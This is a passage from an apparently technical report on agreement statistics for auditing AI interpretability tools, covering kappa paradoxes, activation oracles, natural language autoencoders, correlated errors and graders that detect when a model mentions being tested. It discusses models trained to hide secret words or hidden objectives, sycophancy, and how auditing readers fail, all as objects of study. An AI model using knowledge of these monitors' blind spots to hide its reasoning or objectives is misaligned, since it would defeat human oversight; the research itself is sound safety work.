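The first paradox is that high agreement can come with a low kappa. The coders agree on 85 percent of items in both cases. In the balanced case, they say "yes" to 49 and 46 items, so chance agreement is 0.49 × 0.46 + 0.51 × 0.54, or about 50 percent. Their agreement is 35 points above chance out of a possible 50, a kappa of about 0.70. In the mostly "yes" case, they say "yes" to 90 and 85 items, which raises chance agreement to 78 percent. Their agreement is then only 7 points above chance out of a possible 22, a kappa of about 0.32.

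The second paradox is that kappa can be higher for coders whose overall rates of "yes" differ more. If two coders say "yes" to 60 and 70 of 100 items, chance agreement is 54 percent. If they say "yes" to 60 and 30, chance agreement falls to 46 percent, which raises kappa. Gwet (2002), in *Inter-Rater Reliability*, argues that most researchers would expect kappa to be higher for the coders with similar rates, because they seem to be applying the same standard.

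But the higher kappa in the different-rates case reflects a real difference between the two cases. With different rates, the first coder says "yes" to 60 percent of all items but to 83 percent of those that the second coder marks "yes" (25 of 30). With similar rates, the rise is only from 60 to 64 percent. The coders with different rates respond more to the same features of the items, although one of them needs stronger evidence before saying "yes". Their labels are good enough for deciding which readings most clearly mention a test, but the difference in rates is a serious problem for reporting how many do, because one coder would report 60 percent and the other 30.

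### Proposed remedies

Statisticians have offered several replacements for kappa. The table applies four of them to the same cases.

| Measure | Balanced | Mostly "yes" | Similar rates | Different rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Positive agreement | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Negative agreement | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
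| Gwet's AC1 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

Cicchetti and Feinstein's remedy was to report agreement on "yes" and on "no" separately. Positive agreement is 2a/(2a + b + c), the share of all "yes" marks that the other coder matched, and negative agreement is 2d/(2d + b + c). In the mostly "yes" case, positive agreement is 0.91 but negative agreement is only 0.40, because the coders rarely agreed on which items were "no". Neither figure allows for chance. The coders who open nothing would have a negative agreement of 0.90 because they both write "no" so often. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) also point out, in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, that researchers tend to report a single number in practice.

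Byrt, Bishop and Carlin responded in 1993 with the prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa. They defined a prevalence index, PI = (a − d)/N, and a bias index, BI = (b − c)/N, and showed that

κ = (2Pₒ − 1 − PI² + BI²) / (1 − PI² + BI²)

The formula explains both paradoxes. When agreement is less than perfect, kappa falls as one category becomes more common and rises as the coders' rates move apart. Setting both indices to 0 leaves 2Pₒ − 1, the adjusted kappa. This removes the paradoxes, but the result is just the agreement rate on a different scale. It assumes chance agreement is always 50 percent, so the coders who open nothing would score 0.64. Klaus Krippendorff objects that a correction can't indicate how reliable the data are if it ignores how common the categories are.

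For *K* categories, the equivalent coefficient sets chance agreement at 1/*K*, so adding a category can raise the score even if nobody uses it. Suppose two coders choose between two categories and agree on 60 percent of readings. If someone adds a third category, "unclear", that neither coder ever uses, the same answers now score 0.40 instead of 0.20.

Gwet's AC1 keeps the form of kappa but replaces the chance term with

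Pₑ = 2y(1 − y)

where *y* is the average of the two coders' rates of "yes". Gwet reasons that coders guess on only some items, so chance agreement should never exceed 50 percent. On this formula it falls as the categories become more lopsided, and the mostly "yes" case gets a higher score than the balanced one. The drawback is that 2y(1 − y) is the rate at which two coders who guessed would *disagree*. For the two who open nothing it is 0.18, which gives them an AC1 of 0.78. The measure that Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend, Bangdiwala's B-statistic, gives them 0.80. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* also warns that AC1 and kappa values cannot be compared, so an AC1 of 0.78 is not "substantial" agreement on Landis and Koch's scale.

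Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

With two coders and two categories, Dₒ is the share of items on which the coders differ, and Dₑ is the probability that two labels drawn at random from both coders' pooled labels differ. *Sparse Probability of Agreement* (2022) shows that alpha makes the same kind of correction as kappa, with disagreement in place of agreement. Alpha differs from kappa in pooling the labels. Krippendorff holds that coders should be interchangeable, so their preferences for "yes" or "no" should not affect the estimate of chance. Pooling narrows the gap in the second paradox, from 0.13 and 0.26 to 0.13 and 0.20, but the first paradox remains, so anyone who considers kappa's low score in the mostly "yes" case a defect will object to alpha too.

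### What a rare category can show

Some statisticians deny that the first paradox is a defect. As Xie recounts, Kraemer, Periyakoil and Noda argue that a kappa of 0 means either that the raters can't tell the cases apart or that the cases hardly differ. Xie is unconvinced, because two qualified professionals who agree 80 or 90 percent of the time must surely have some reliability. But that reply assumes the raters are qualified, which the test was meant to determine.

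Gwet compares kappa and AC1 for two coders who are each right 90 percent of the time, on both true "yes" items and true "no" items. The coders agree on 82 percent of items no matter how common "yes" is. When half the items are truly "yes", kappa and AC1 are both 0.64. When 1 percent are, kappa falls to 0.07 and AC1 rises to 0.78, and when none are, kappa is 0. Gwet counts kappa's drop against it, because the coders are equally skilled in every case.

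Yet when no item is truly "yes", these skilled coders produce the same table as the two who never open a reading. Both pairs agree on "no" for about 81 items in 100, agree on "yes" for about one, and disagree on the other 18. Any coefficient calculated from the table alone is therefore the same for both pairs. The kappa of 0 correctly reflects the lack of evidence in the data that the coders can recognise a "yes". The AC1 of 0.78 would reasonably describe the skilled pair, but only to someone who already knew they were skilled.

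Real data can show the same problem. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, asked three evaluators to classify 57 clinical trials. One question was whether each trial randomized individuals or whole communities. The evaluators agreed on the answer for 84 percent of the trials, yet kappa was 0.04, while AC1 was 0.88. Zec and colleagues conclude that AC1 might always be the better choice.

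The counts behind these figures support the opposite reading. The three evaluators chose "community" for four, zero and six trials. An agreement rate of 84 percent means that all three gave the same answer for 48 of the 57 trials. Since one evaluator never chose "community", all ten "community" marks must fall in the other nine trials, so two evaluators agreed on "community" only once. AC1 is high because the evaluators agreed on the many ordinary trials. They almost never agreed on "community" trials, and kappa, unlike AC1, reflects this. Kappa's 95 percent confidence interval runs from −1 to 1, so the sample also had far too few community trials to show how well the evaluators could recognise one.

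A low kappa for a rare category is a reason to collect better data before blaming the coders. A researcher can add items that are likely to be "yes", such as readings found by searching for "evaluation" or "benchmark". The new kappa will measure agreement on this enriched sample, and agreement on rare cases in everyday use may be lower.

### The 97 percent agreement with the grader

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built an automatic grader, and two members of their team agreed with it on 97 percent of 186 readings. Part of that agreement could have come from chance. The grader checks whether a reading mentions being tested, and a description of the task's format alone doesn't count. "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" counts, because GPQA is a science benchmark for language models, but "Indian chemistry exam format" does not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe this distinction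 as the main difficulty in designing the grader.

The 97 percent figure comes without a breakdown of how many readings fell into each category, and kappa depends on that breakdown. With 186 readings, 97 percent agreement means about six disagreements. The table shows three hypothetical splits, all with three disagreements in each direction.

| Both "yes" | Disagreements | Both "no" | Agreement | Kappa | Positive agreement |
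|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 6 | 90 | 97% | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 7 | 6 | 173 | 97% | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 6 | 179 | 97% | 0.23 | 0.25 |

If the grader and the humans shared 90 "yes" marks, the grader would be an excellent substitute for a human. If they shared only one, the grader would miss three of the four readings that the humans had marked "yes", and the 97 percent agreement would come almost entirely from readings that obviously didn't mention a test. AC1 would be between 0.94 and 0.97 in all three cases, so it would not reveal this failure.

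Other results in the same paper make a high rate of false alarms unlikely, at least in ordinary use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled fifty readings from each of fifty transcripts of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. The grader flags a transcript if it finds a mention of a test in even one reading. It flagged only two transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations, and none of the 2,400 readings from the other 48. If it had wrongly flagged just 1 percent of readings, independently of each other, about 39 percent of transcripts unrelated to evaluations would have contained at least one false alarm. The Claude Code result provides little evidence about readings from benchmark transcripts, which are harder cases because they are full of exam formats and coding tasks.

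Even a kappa of 1 would show only that the raters agree about the content of the readings. For example, a human and the grader can both recognise that the phrase "Consistent with swebench task format" refers to a benchmark. Their agreement doesn't show whether Claude believed it was being tested, only recognised a familiar format, or did neither and the verbalizer invented the phrase.

Agreement is also weaker evidence when researchers have adjusted the grader to produce it. For another part of the paper, two authors graded 22 auditing reports by hand and revised the grader's instructions until its verdicts matched theirs. They then used those instructions, without further changes, on every report. This is a sensible way to put human judgment into a rubric, but the match on those 22 reports isn't an independent estimate of reliability, because they revised the instructions to produce it.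 An independent estimate would require reports not used for tuning.

### An oracle that defaults to "No"

Lopsided answers can also come from the reader. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles built on Qwen models often answer "No" to yes-or-no questions, whatever the question. The original oracle detected sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear) with an accuracy of 0.50, no better than guessing.

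An auditor who resampled such an oracle would see almost perfect agreement. If every answer to every item is "No", the agreement rate, the adjusted kappa and AC1 all equal 1. Kappa is undefined, because chance agreement is also 1 and the formula divides 0 by 0. Undefined is the most accurate result here, since constant answers don't show whether the oracle can tell one item from another.

The oracle had information about sycophancy, but its strong bias toward answering "No" hid it. Bauer and colleagues ranked the items by the difference between the oracle's logits for "Yes" and "No", the scores from which it computes token probabilities. This ranking gave an AUROC of 0.83, where guessing gives 0.5.

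Suppose, as an invented example, that each resampled answer has a 0.3 probability of being "Yes" for every sycophantic item and 0.1 for every other item. The most frequent answer will nearly always be "No", so a majority vote will be wrong on almost every sycophantic item. But twenty samples would contain about six "Yes" answers for a sycophantic item and about two for any other, so an auditor could learn a lot by comparing the counts between items. The chance that two samples match is 0.58 for the sycophantic items and 0.82 for the others, so lower agreement is the warning sign. If the two probabilities were 0.007 and 0.002 instead, twenty samples would usually all be "No" for both kinds of item, and the auditor would need the logits to see the difference.

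Researchers should measure how an oracle's answer to a question changes between activations before giving any weight to how often it repeats that answer. Ten "No" answers about a hidden objective are weak evidence that a model has no such objective if the oracle also gives ten "No" answers about models known to have one.

### A chance level for free text

Kappa requires categories, but NLA readings are paragraphs. *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (Braylan, Alonso and Lease, 2022) describes a way to estimate chance agreement from the texts themselves. It requires a distance function, which measures how different two texts are. The average distance between texts about the same item is the observed disagreement, and the average distance between texts about different items is the disagreement expected by chance.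 Putting the two into Krippendorff's formula gives an alpha for free text.

An auditor would apply this to a reader by drawing several readings of each of many activations. Suppose the average distance is 0.4 between two readings of the same activation and 0.8 between readings of different activations. Alpha is then 1 − 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. If readings of different activations were also 0.4 apart, alpha would be 0. Readings of the same activation would still be as similar as before, but only because the reader writes in much the same way for every activation.

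The result depends heavily on the distance function. Braylan and colleagues tested four on the same English translations of Japanese sentences. Alpha was 0.17 with a function that compares short sequences of words, 0.28 with the crudest function, which counts changed letters, and 0.45 with one that uses a language model to compare meanings. The translations were mostly reliable, yet all these values are far below 0.667, which Krippendorff once called the lowest conceivable limit for acceptable data.

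Part of the trouble is that alpha compares only averages. Two good translations of a sentence may be far apart and still be much closer to each other than to a translation of any other sentence. Braylan and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, σ, which is the share of same-item distances for which fewer than 5 percent of different-item distances are smaller. For the translations, σ rose, as one would expect, from 0.54 when they counted letters to 0.81 when they compared words and 0.90 when they compared meanings. They treat σ as a lower bound on how much of the agreement goes beyond chance.

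Neither measure removes the effect of temperature. With greedy decoding, alpha is 1 as long as different activations get different texts.

#### Words that a reader uses for everything

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a control of this kind with the secret-word game. For each of twenty words, they subtracted the original model's activation from that of a version fine-tuned to hide the word, and an NLA described the difference. They then counted how often the readings named the hidden word and each of the other nineteen. Most words appeared far more often in readings of the model trained to hide them. The clear exception was "book", and to a lesser extent "song", which the NLAs mentioned frequently for every model, so the high success rates for these two words were largely due to the NLAs' general habits.

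The same control helped to assess the further training that Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave two of the NLAs. This training rewarded readings for naming the secret, so it might simply have taught the NLAs to mention more nouns. On seven words kept out of training, the Qwen2.5-7B reader's rate of naming the right word rose from 9.2 to 35.8 percent, while its rate for most of the wrong words stayed below 2 percent. This is convincing evidence that the reader had become better at reading the activations. The gain for Gemma-3-12B was much smaller, from 5.9 to 10.0 percent.

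Recurring phrases can also distract whoever interprets the readings. In another experiment, Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave a language-model agent readings from models that had learned to misbehave through fine-tuning on harmful advice, and asked it to work out what the fine-tuning had changed. Nearly all the readings opened with a label for genre and format, such as "Blog-style article tone", while only some mentioned the subject of the harmful advice. The agent treated the recurring labels as the main finding and usually missed the misbehaviour. Its reports averaged 2.67 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 3.18 for reports that used an activation oracle.

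A chance level would have helped here. Suppose a genre label occurs in 95 percent of a model's readings and a mention of risky investments in 30 percent. Suppose also that, in readings of unrelated models, the label occurs 94 percent of the time and the mention 1 percent. An auditor then learns almost nothing about this model from the label, while the mention occurs thirty times as often as expected by chance. Ranking phrases by how often they recur would still put the label first.

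#### Loose matching and vague wording

The chance level also depends on the rule for counting a match. Blasi Núñez and colleagues sometimes count a success if any of four readings contains the target word. A word that appears in 10 percent of readings by chance will appear in at least one of four about 34 percent of the time, and in at least one of fifty about 99 percent of the time. The control has to use the same rule, or a word the reader habitually produces will look like a discovery. Accepting more words as matches also raises the chance level. Besides the secret words, Blasi Núñez and colleagues searched for general signs of concealment, such as "hint" and "secret". They advise caution because those results depend on exactly which words are in the list.

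Vague wording also makes matches more likely, and a chance level can correct for this. "The model is considering how to continue" would fit nearly every activation, so readings of unrelated activations would share it too. Suppose two readings of the same activation share a specific claim 30 percent of the time, and readings of unrelated activations share one 2 percent of the time. Agreement beyond chance, calculated as in kappa, is (0.30 − 0.02)/0.98, or 0.29. If a coder instead counts any two readings with the same general theme as a match, the rates might rise to 90 and 88 percent. Raw agreement would triple, but agreement beyond chance would fall to 0.02/0.12, or 0.17.

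The unrelated activations should still come from similar passages. If they come from recipes, readings of a courtroom scene will beat the chance level merely by mentioning the law. Bauer and colleagues use an even stricter comparison in one of their tests. They give the oracle activations from identical tokens that followed different earlier text, and check whether its answers differ in a meaningful way, which they won't if the oracle only recognises the tokens.

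### Perfect scores for wrong answers

These corrections remove agreement that would occur without any evidence, but they cannot remove agreement on a mistake, because the formulas contain only the coders' answers. Suppose that 50 of 100 readings mention a test, and that two coders both misread the instructions and mark every reading the wrong way round. Both say "yes" to the same 50 readings and "no" to the other 50. Observed agreement is 1 and chance agreement is 0.5, so kappa is (1 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 1. Positive agreement, negative agreement, the adjusted kappa, AC1 and alpha are also 1.

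Reversing every answer in any of the tables above swaps *a* with *d* and *b* with *c*. Kappa, the adjusted kappa, AC1 and alpha stay the same, while positive and negative agreement exchange values. Because of this symmetry, Dawid and Skene's method has to assume that coders do better than guessing.

Free text has the same problem. If the hypothetical NLA that swaps "mouse" and "rabbit" always described the same activation in the same words and different activations in different words, its chance-corrected alpha would be 1, even though every mention of either animal would be wrong.

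## Whether repeated readings share their errors

Kappa and similar agreement measures give a perfect score to two readings that contain the same mistake, so how strongly repetition supports a claim depends on how often readings are wrong in the same way. Readings share an error when their mistakes have a common cause. Researchers have studied shared errors mostly in language models that answer ordinary questions, and more recently in readers of activations.

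### The effective number of readings

Suppose that the errors of *n* readings all have the variance σ², and that any two of them have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error is then

σ² · (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

For independent errors ρ is 0, and the variance is σ²/n. Comparing the two expressions gives the effective number of readings, which is how many independent readings would produce an equally precise average:

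n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Twenty readings whose errors have a correlation ρ of 0.3 provide about as much evidence as three independent readings (20/6.7). Two hundred are equivalent to only about 3.3, and adding more would barely help, because the equivalent number of independent readings cannot exceed 1/ρ.

The random draws for a single activation are independent, so within one reader the correlation comes from differences between activations. Let *e* be the chance that a reading of a given activation is wrong, and ē its average over all activations. If a wrong reading counts as 1 and a right one as 0, then

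ρ = Var(e) / (ē(1 − ē))

A reader that is wrong 30 percent of the time overall can have any ρ from 0 to 1. If it is wrong 30 percent of the time on every activation, ρ is 0 and each reading counts as independent evidence. If it is always wrong on 30 percent of activations and always right on the rest, ρ is 1 and twenty readings provide no more evidence than one. If it is wrong 5 percent of the time on half of the activations and 55 percent of the time on the other half, ρ is about 0.3. On yes-or-no questions, a majority vote of twenty readings would then be right on almost all of the first half but wrong more often than right on the second. Calculating ρ requires known answers because it depends on *e*, which is an error rate.

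### When unanimity counts against a claim

By this formula, extra readings can be useless but never harmful. They can be harmful if the reader may have a hidden fault. Suppose an auditor begins with a probability of 0.8 that the reader is sound and a certain claim is true, and 0.2 that the reader is biased towards the claim and the claim is false. A sound reader makes the claim in 80 percent of readings, because a true claim doesn't come up every time. A biased one makes it in 90 percent. After *n* readings that all make the claim, the probability that it is true is

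P = 0.8 · 0.8ⁿ / (0.8 · 0.8ⁿ + 0.2 · 0.9ⁿ)

If every reading makes the claim, the probability that it is right is 0.78 after one reading, 0.55 after ten and 0.28 after twenty, because each further reading multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.9. A sound reader would probably leave the claim out of a few readings, so the longer every reading includes it, the more likely it is that the reader is biased. If only eight of ten readings make the claim, its probability is 0.86 rather than 0.55.

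The result depends on the biased reader repeating itself more often than the sound one. If the biased reader made the false claim in only 70 percent of readings, ten unanimous readings would raise the probability to 0.94. In the secret-word experiments, Torrielli and colleagues found that answers with more agreement across readings were more often right, so those oracles did not generally behave like the biased reader. An auditor with a new question doesn't know whether the oracle will behave like the biased reader on it.

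Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, worked out the general form of this effect. In their first example, archaeologists find a Roman pot that is equally likely to come from Britain or Italy. A test for a trace element is positive for 70 percent of British pots and 30 percent of Italian ones. But 1 percent of pots come from workshops that added the element, and those test positive 90 percent of the time wherever they were made. The probability that the pot is British is 70 percent after one positive test and peaks at 95 percent after five. It then falls to 62 percent after twenty and continues towards 50 percent. The limit is 50 percent because the added element is no evidence of origin. The example with the biased reader differs because it assumed that a biased reader's claim is false.

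The fault can matter even when it is very rare. Gunn and colleagues applied the same model to police line-ups, using error rates from experiments with witnesses. If one line-up in 10,000 is so badly run that witnesses nearly always pick the suspect, ten unanimous identifications are weaker evidence of guilt than three. They connect this with a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if all its judges condemned him.

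### Wrong answers that a model repeats

The failure rates in these examples are assumptions. Real rates are easiest to find in question answering, where researchers can look up the truth. A common way to detect invented answers there is semantic entropy. The method samples several answers to a question, groups those with the same meaning and calculates

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*. Ten answers that split evenly between two meanings give 0.69, and ten with one meaning give 0. A high value marks an answer as doubtful, so the method misses any mistake that the model makes every time.

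Models often repeat the same mistake across samples, although the measured rate depends on what counts as a repeat. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that for about 12 percent of one small model's hallucinations, all ten outputs were identical. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reports that in 39 to 99 percent of hallucinations, depending on the data set, all the samples had the same meaning. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan and colleagues (2026) took three samples per question from four models. In 16 to 77 percent of hallucinations, at least two of the three samples gave the same wrong answer. In one case, all three stated that Masahito Noto plays baseball, when he plays football.

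Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeated in all fifteen samples. Semantic entropy separated scattered errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but for repeated errors it was 0.36 to 0.54, about the same as guessing or worse. Much of this follows from the definition, since an error that never varies has almost no entropy. But methods that don't use agreement also did worse on repeated errors. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, the AUROC of a probe on the model's activations fell from 0.92 to 0.79, so repeated errors look more like right answers even inside the model.

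Larger models don't seem to avoid the problem. Tan and colleagues found that scattered errors became much rarer as models grew, while repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that students had collected from three versions of GPT-4.1 (2025). On difficult science questions, the largest version reached at least 80 percent agreement in 77 percent of cases, and its most frequent answer was wrong in 48 percent of those cases. Its answers were more consistent than the middle-sized version's but no more accurate. Agreement still correlated with correctness in all twelve comparisons, at 0.20 to 0.59.

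In longer texts, one mistake can also lead to others. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, compared the first false claim in a run with the false claims directly after it. There were nearly four times as many later claims, but their semantic entropy was 28 to 34 percent lower. Once a false statement is in the text, every sampled continuation starts from it. The experiment compares two kinds of false claim, so it doesn't show how many of either kind a detector would miss.

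Even in a short reading, the opening words can influence the rest. Suppose someone kept the opening "A scene from a crime novel" and resampled only what followed. Many of the resulting readings would describe fictional judges, and the person would conclude that the readings agreed the text was fiction, even though they all started from the same opening. Generating each reading from the first word avoids this problem. An oracle's answers always share a starting point, though, because they all follow the same question.

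### Wrong answers that different models share

Checking a second model often exposes errors that the first one repeats. In Tan and colleagues' study, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. Darshan and colleagues compared two models on 347 questions that both got wrong. The first model repeated its error on 248 of these, and the second also repeated an error on only 67 of the 248, or 27 percent. On the other 99 questions, where the first model's wrong answers varied, the second repeated an error 17 percent of the time, so repetition in one model was only a weak sign of repetition in the other.

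Multiple-choice tests give less favourable results. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on questions with one right and three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60 percent of the time, whereas random choice would give 33 percent. More accurate models agreed on errors more often, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a higher figure, 87 percent, among models that missed the same question. In that study, a vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 percent of questions and the best single model on 90.5 percent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent.

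These results don't conflict with the 9.6 percent. Kim and colleagues count only questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues also include those that the second model answered correctly. A short list of options also makes models more likely to choose the same wrong answer, particularly if one wrong option is more plausible than the others. And some apparent errors of the most accurate models may be mistakes in the answer key. An NLA reading is open text, so errors should match by coincidence less often than in multiple choice. If an oracle is asked a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always match.

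Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula for the effective number to nine models from seven developers. Each model judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and an error meant disagreeing with the majority of 100 people. The errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine votes were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. With the same average correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

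The nine agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 290 of those, or 90.9 percent. Independent votes of the same quality would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. Kohli also tried Dawid and Skene's method of weighting coders, but it recovered little of the lost accuracy. People often disagree on these items too, so some of the "errors" may be defensible answers. For forecasts of real events, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among three leading models, so the three together provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones. Forecasting is an extreme case, because an event nobody could foresee makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

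Looking inside the models doesn't make their errors more independent, at least with probes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge whether claims were true, once from their written answers and once from probes on their activations. If the two accept false claims at the rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, they both accept the same false claim at the rate

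FA = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Probes reduced this rate from 13.3 to 9.1 percent of false claims. But their errors were slightly more correlated than those of written answers (0.28 versus 0.25), so the whole improvement came from greater accuracy.

Choosing two models from different families lowered the correlation for one kind of probe from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. For another kind of probe, joint acceptance rose slightly. The formula shows why the effect is small. If each model accepts 20 percent of false claims, that drop in correlation lowers joint acceptance from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Halving both error rates while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would lower it to 4.2 percent. An auditor choosing a second reader may therefore gain less from a different model family than from a lower error rate.

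### Oracles that give the same answer to different activations

In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), Jakkli and colleagues tested released oracles for the Qwen3 models on safety-related tasks. In one task, the target model received an arithmetic problem and the oracle had to predict the answer before the model wrote it. The oracle kept giving the same few numbers, and "10" and "12" came up for every problem, whether the true answer was 138 or −8369. An auditor who resampled on only one problem could easily have mistaken "12" for a calculation in progress, but a second problem would have been enough to correct the mistake. The right number might still have been among the oracle's less probable answers, but the researchers did not test for this.

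Another task kept the text the same and changed the model's state. The researchers wrote 25 pairs of problems, each with a complete version and one that lacked necessary information. For example, one version gave a swimming pool's length and width, and the other gave only its area. They collected 54 fragments of the model's reasoning that could occur with either version, such as "No, because it's a". For each fragment, the oracle received the activations from both versions and had to judge whether information was missing. Its judgment was the same for both versions in 53 of 54 cases. It also reported missing information 59 percent of the time when nothing was missing, and never identified what was missing.

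Text inversion, in which a reader answers by reconstructing nearby text, would produce this pattern. The pattern isn't proof, because the activations of such short fragments may not have encoded the missing information, in which case no reader could have found it. A further experiment also suggests text inversion. Jakkli and colleagues edited a model's earlier reasoning so that the model would change course for a different reason, while the tokens that the oracle received stayed the same. In one case, they replaced an algebraic check of 17 × 23 = 391 with a check of the last digit. The oracle's answer changed accordingly, but the words "units digit" appeared just before the tokens it received. In 15 edited examples, every correct change in the oracle's answer repeated a keyword from the preceding text.

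The oracle's own knowledge caused a different problem. An oracle for Qwen3 is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3, so it has learned the same facts. Jakkli and colleagues asked whether the target model was concealing information about topics that China censors, such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The oracle revealed this information even when it was given no activations, sometimes more readily than when it had them. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) makes the more general point that a reader which knows something the target model doesn't can produce a fluent answer that describes nothing in the target. Repeated answers could then agree simply because the fact is well known.

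Oracles sometimes use the activation. When the researchers added a weak "pirate" vector to a model, its text hardly changed and another language model did not detect the change, but the oracle did. The secret-word results of *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* are even better evidence that NLAs use the activation. Text inversion cannot explain these results, because every model received the same prompt. The reader's own knowledge cannot explain them either, because the researchers used NLAs trained on the original models, before anyone had added a secret.

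Another result in the same paper is weaker evidence of this kind. Readings of malicious instructions hidden in a prompt mentioned an attack 13 to 66 times more often than readings of the surrounding text, but a reader could produce that difference by reconstructing the instructions.

### An autoencoder that learned false descriptions

NLAs can also acquire shared errors in training. Zhang and Turner (2026) studied this by changing the summaries used to warm-start an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. In one version, they asked Claude to write false statements loosely related to each passage. For a passage about a Latin American textile workshop, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the fourteenth century. They then ran the usual reinforcement learning, which rewards only reconstruction.

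| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

By the end, the NLA with the false start reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal one, although 99.3 percent of its claims were implausible, meaning untrue of the passage. Two autoencoders can therefore reconstruct the same activations about equally well yet differ greatly in how often their claims are true.

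Two other versions of the experiment support the opposite view. In the first, every summary ended with the Roman senator Cato's line "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed". The verbalizer reliably reproduced the sentence after its warm start, but reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps, about an eighth of the training. In the second, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves. After 100 steps, 9 percent of readings still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps, 0.6 percent did.

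The difference is probably in how much the words help reconstruction. A sentence that is the same for every activation doesn't help tell them apart and takes up space in a reading of at most 150 tokens, so training removes it. A false statement that varies with the passage can still help rebuild the activation, much like the private wording that Dingeto found. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to remove errors common to all activations but keep many that depend on the activation. Errors that depend on the activation are harder to detect by agreement because, like real content, they can recur across readings of one activation and be absent from readings of others.

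Zhang and Turner measured plausibility rather than agreement, so their results don't show how often the false claims recur between readings. They also used one small model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the usual number. Even the normal NLA became less plausible in training. Lek and colleagues found a similar trend in three other training runs, where unsupported claims and badly written text became more common as reconstruction improved, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96.

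Some false details are easy to catch because they change from one mention to the next. Lek and colleagues quote a reading of a passage in which a singer's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. That single reading gives the name as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The recurring claim, that the text is about someone's real name, is correct, and the invented names vary. People who trust agreement expect this pattern, which holds here because the reader had no fixed wrong name to repeat.

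### Explanations of networks that had learned nothing

Interpretability researchers had already seen explanations that shared a misleading cause. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a network's decision. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced networks' learned weights with random ones and found that the maps from some methods barely changed. The outlines of objects in the image had evidently shaped those maps more than anything the network had learned. Repeating such a method on the same image would have produced the same convincing map each time.

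Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. Another language model then described each feature and used the description to predict where the feature would be active. In many settings, these predictions were about as accurate for random networks as for trained ones. When the researchers kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing.

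The likely reason is that a random network still passes on information about which token it received. Many features in the random networks responded to a single token, while features in the trained networks became less token-specific in later layers. Descriptions of the random networks' features were therefore often accurate, but they described the text rather than anything the network had learned. Smaller models showed a clearer difference between trained and random weights, so the check doesn't fail everywhere.

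Applying the check to a finished NLA would not be very informative, because activations from a random network would be unlike anything in the verbalizer's training, and that alone might make it write nonsense. It would be fairer to train a new NLA on the random network. If its readings described the model's plans and suspicions as fluently as before, those descriptions could not reflect computation the network had learned, because a random network has not been trained.

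### Which repetition exposes which error

The cases above have four main causes, and each calls for a different kind of repetition.

| Cause of the shared error | Repetition that usually preserves it | Repetition that can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Resampling, or a new seed with the same data | Retraining on descriptions from another source |
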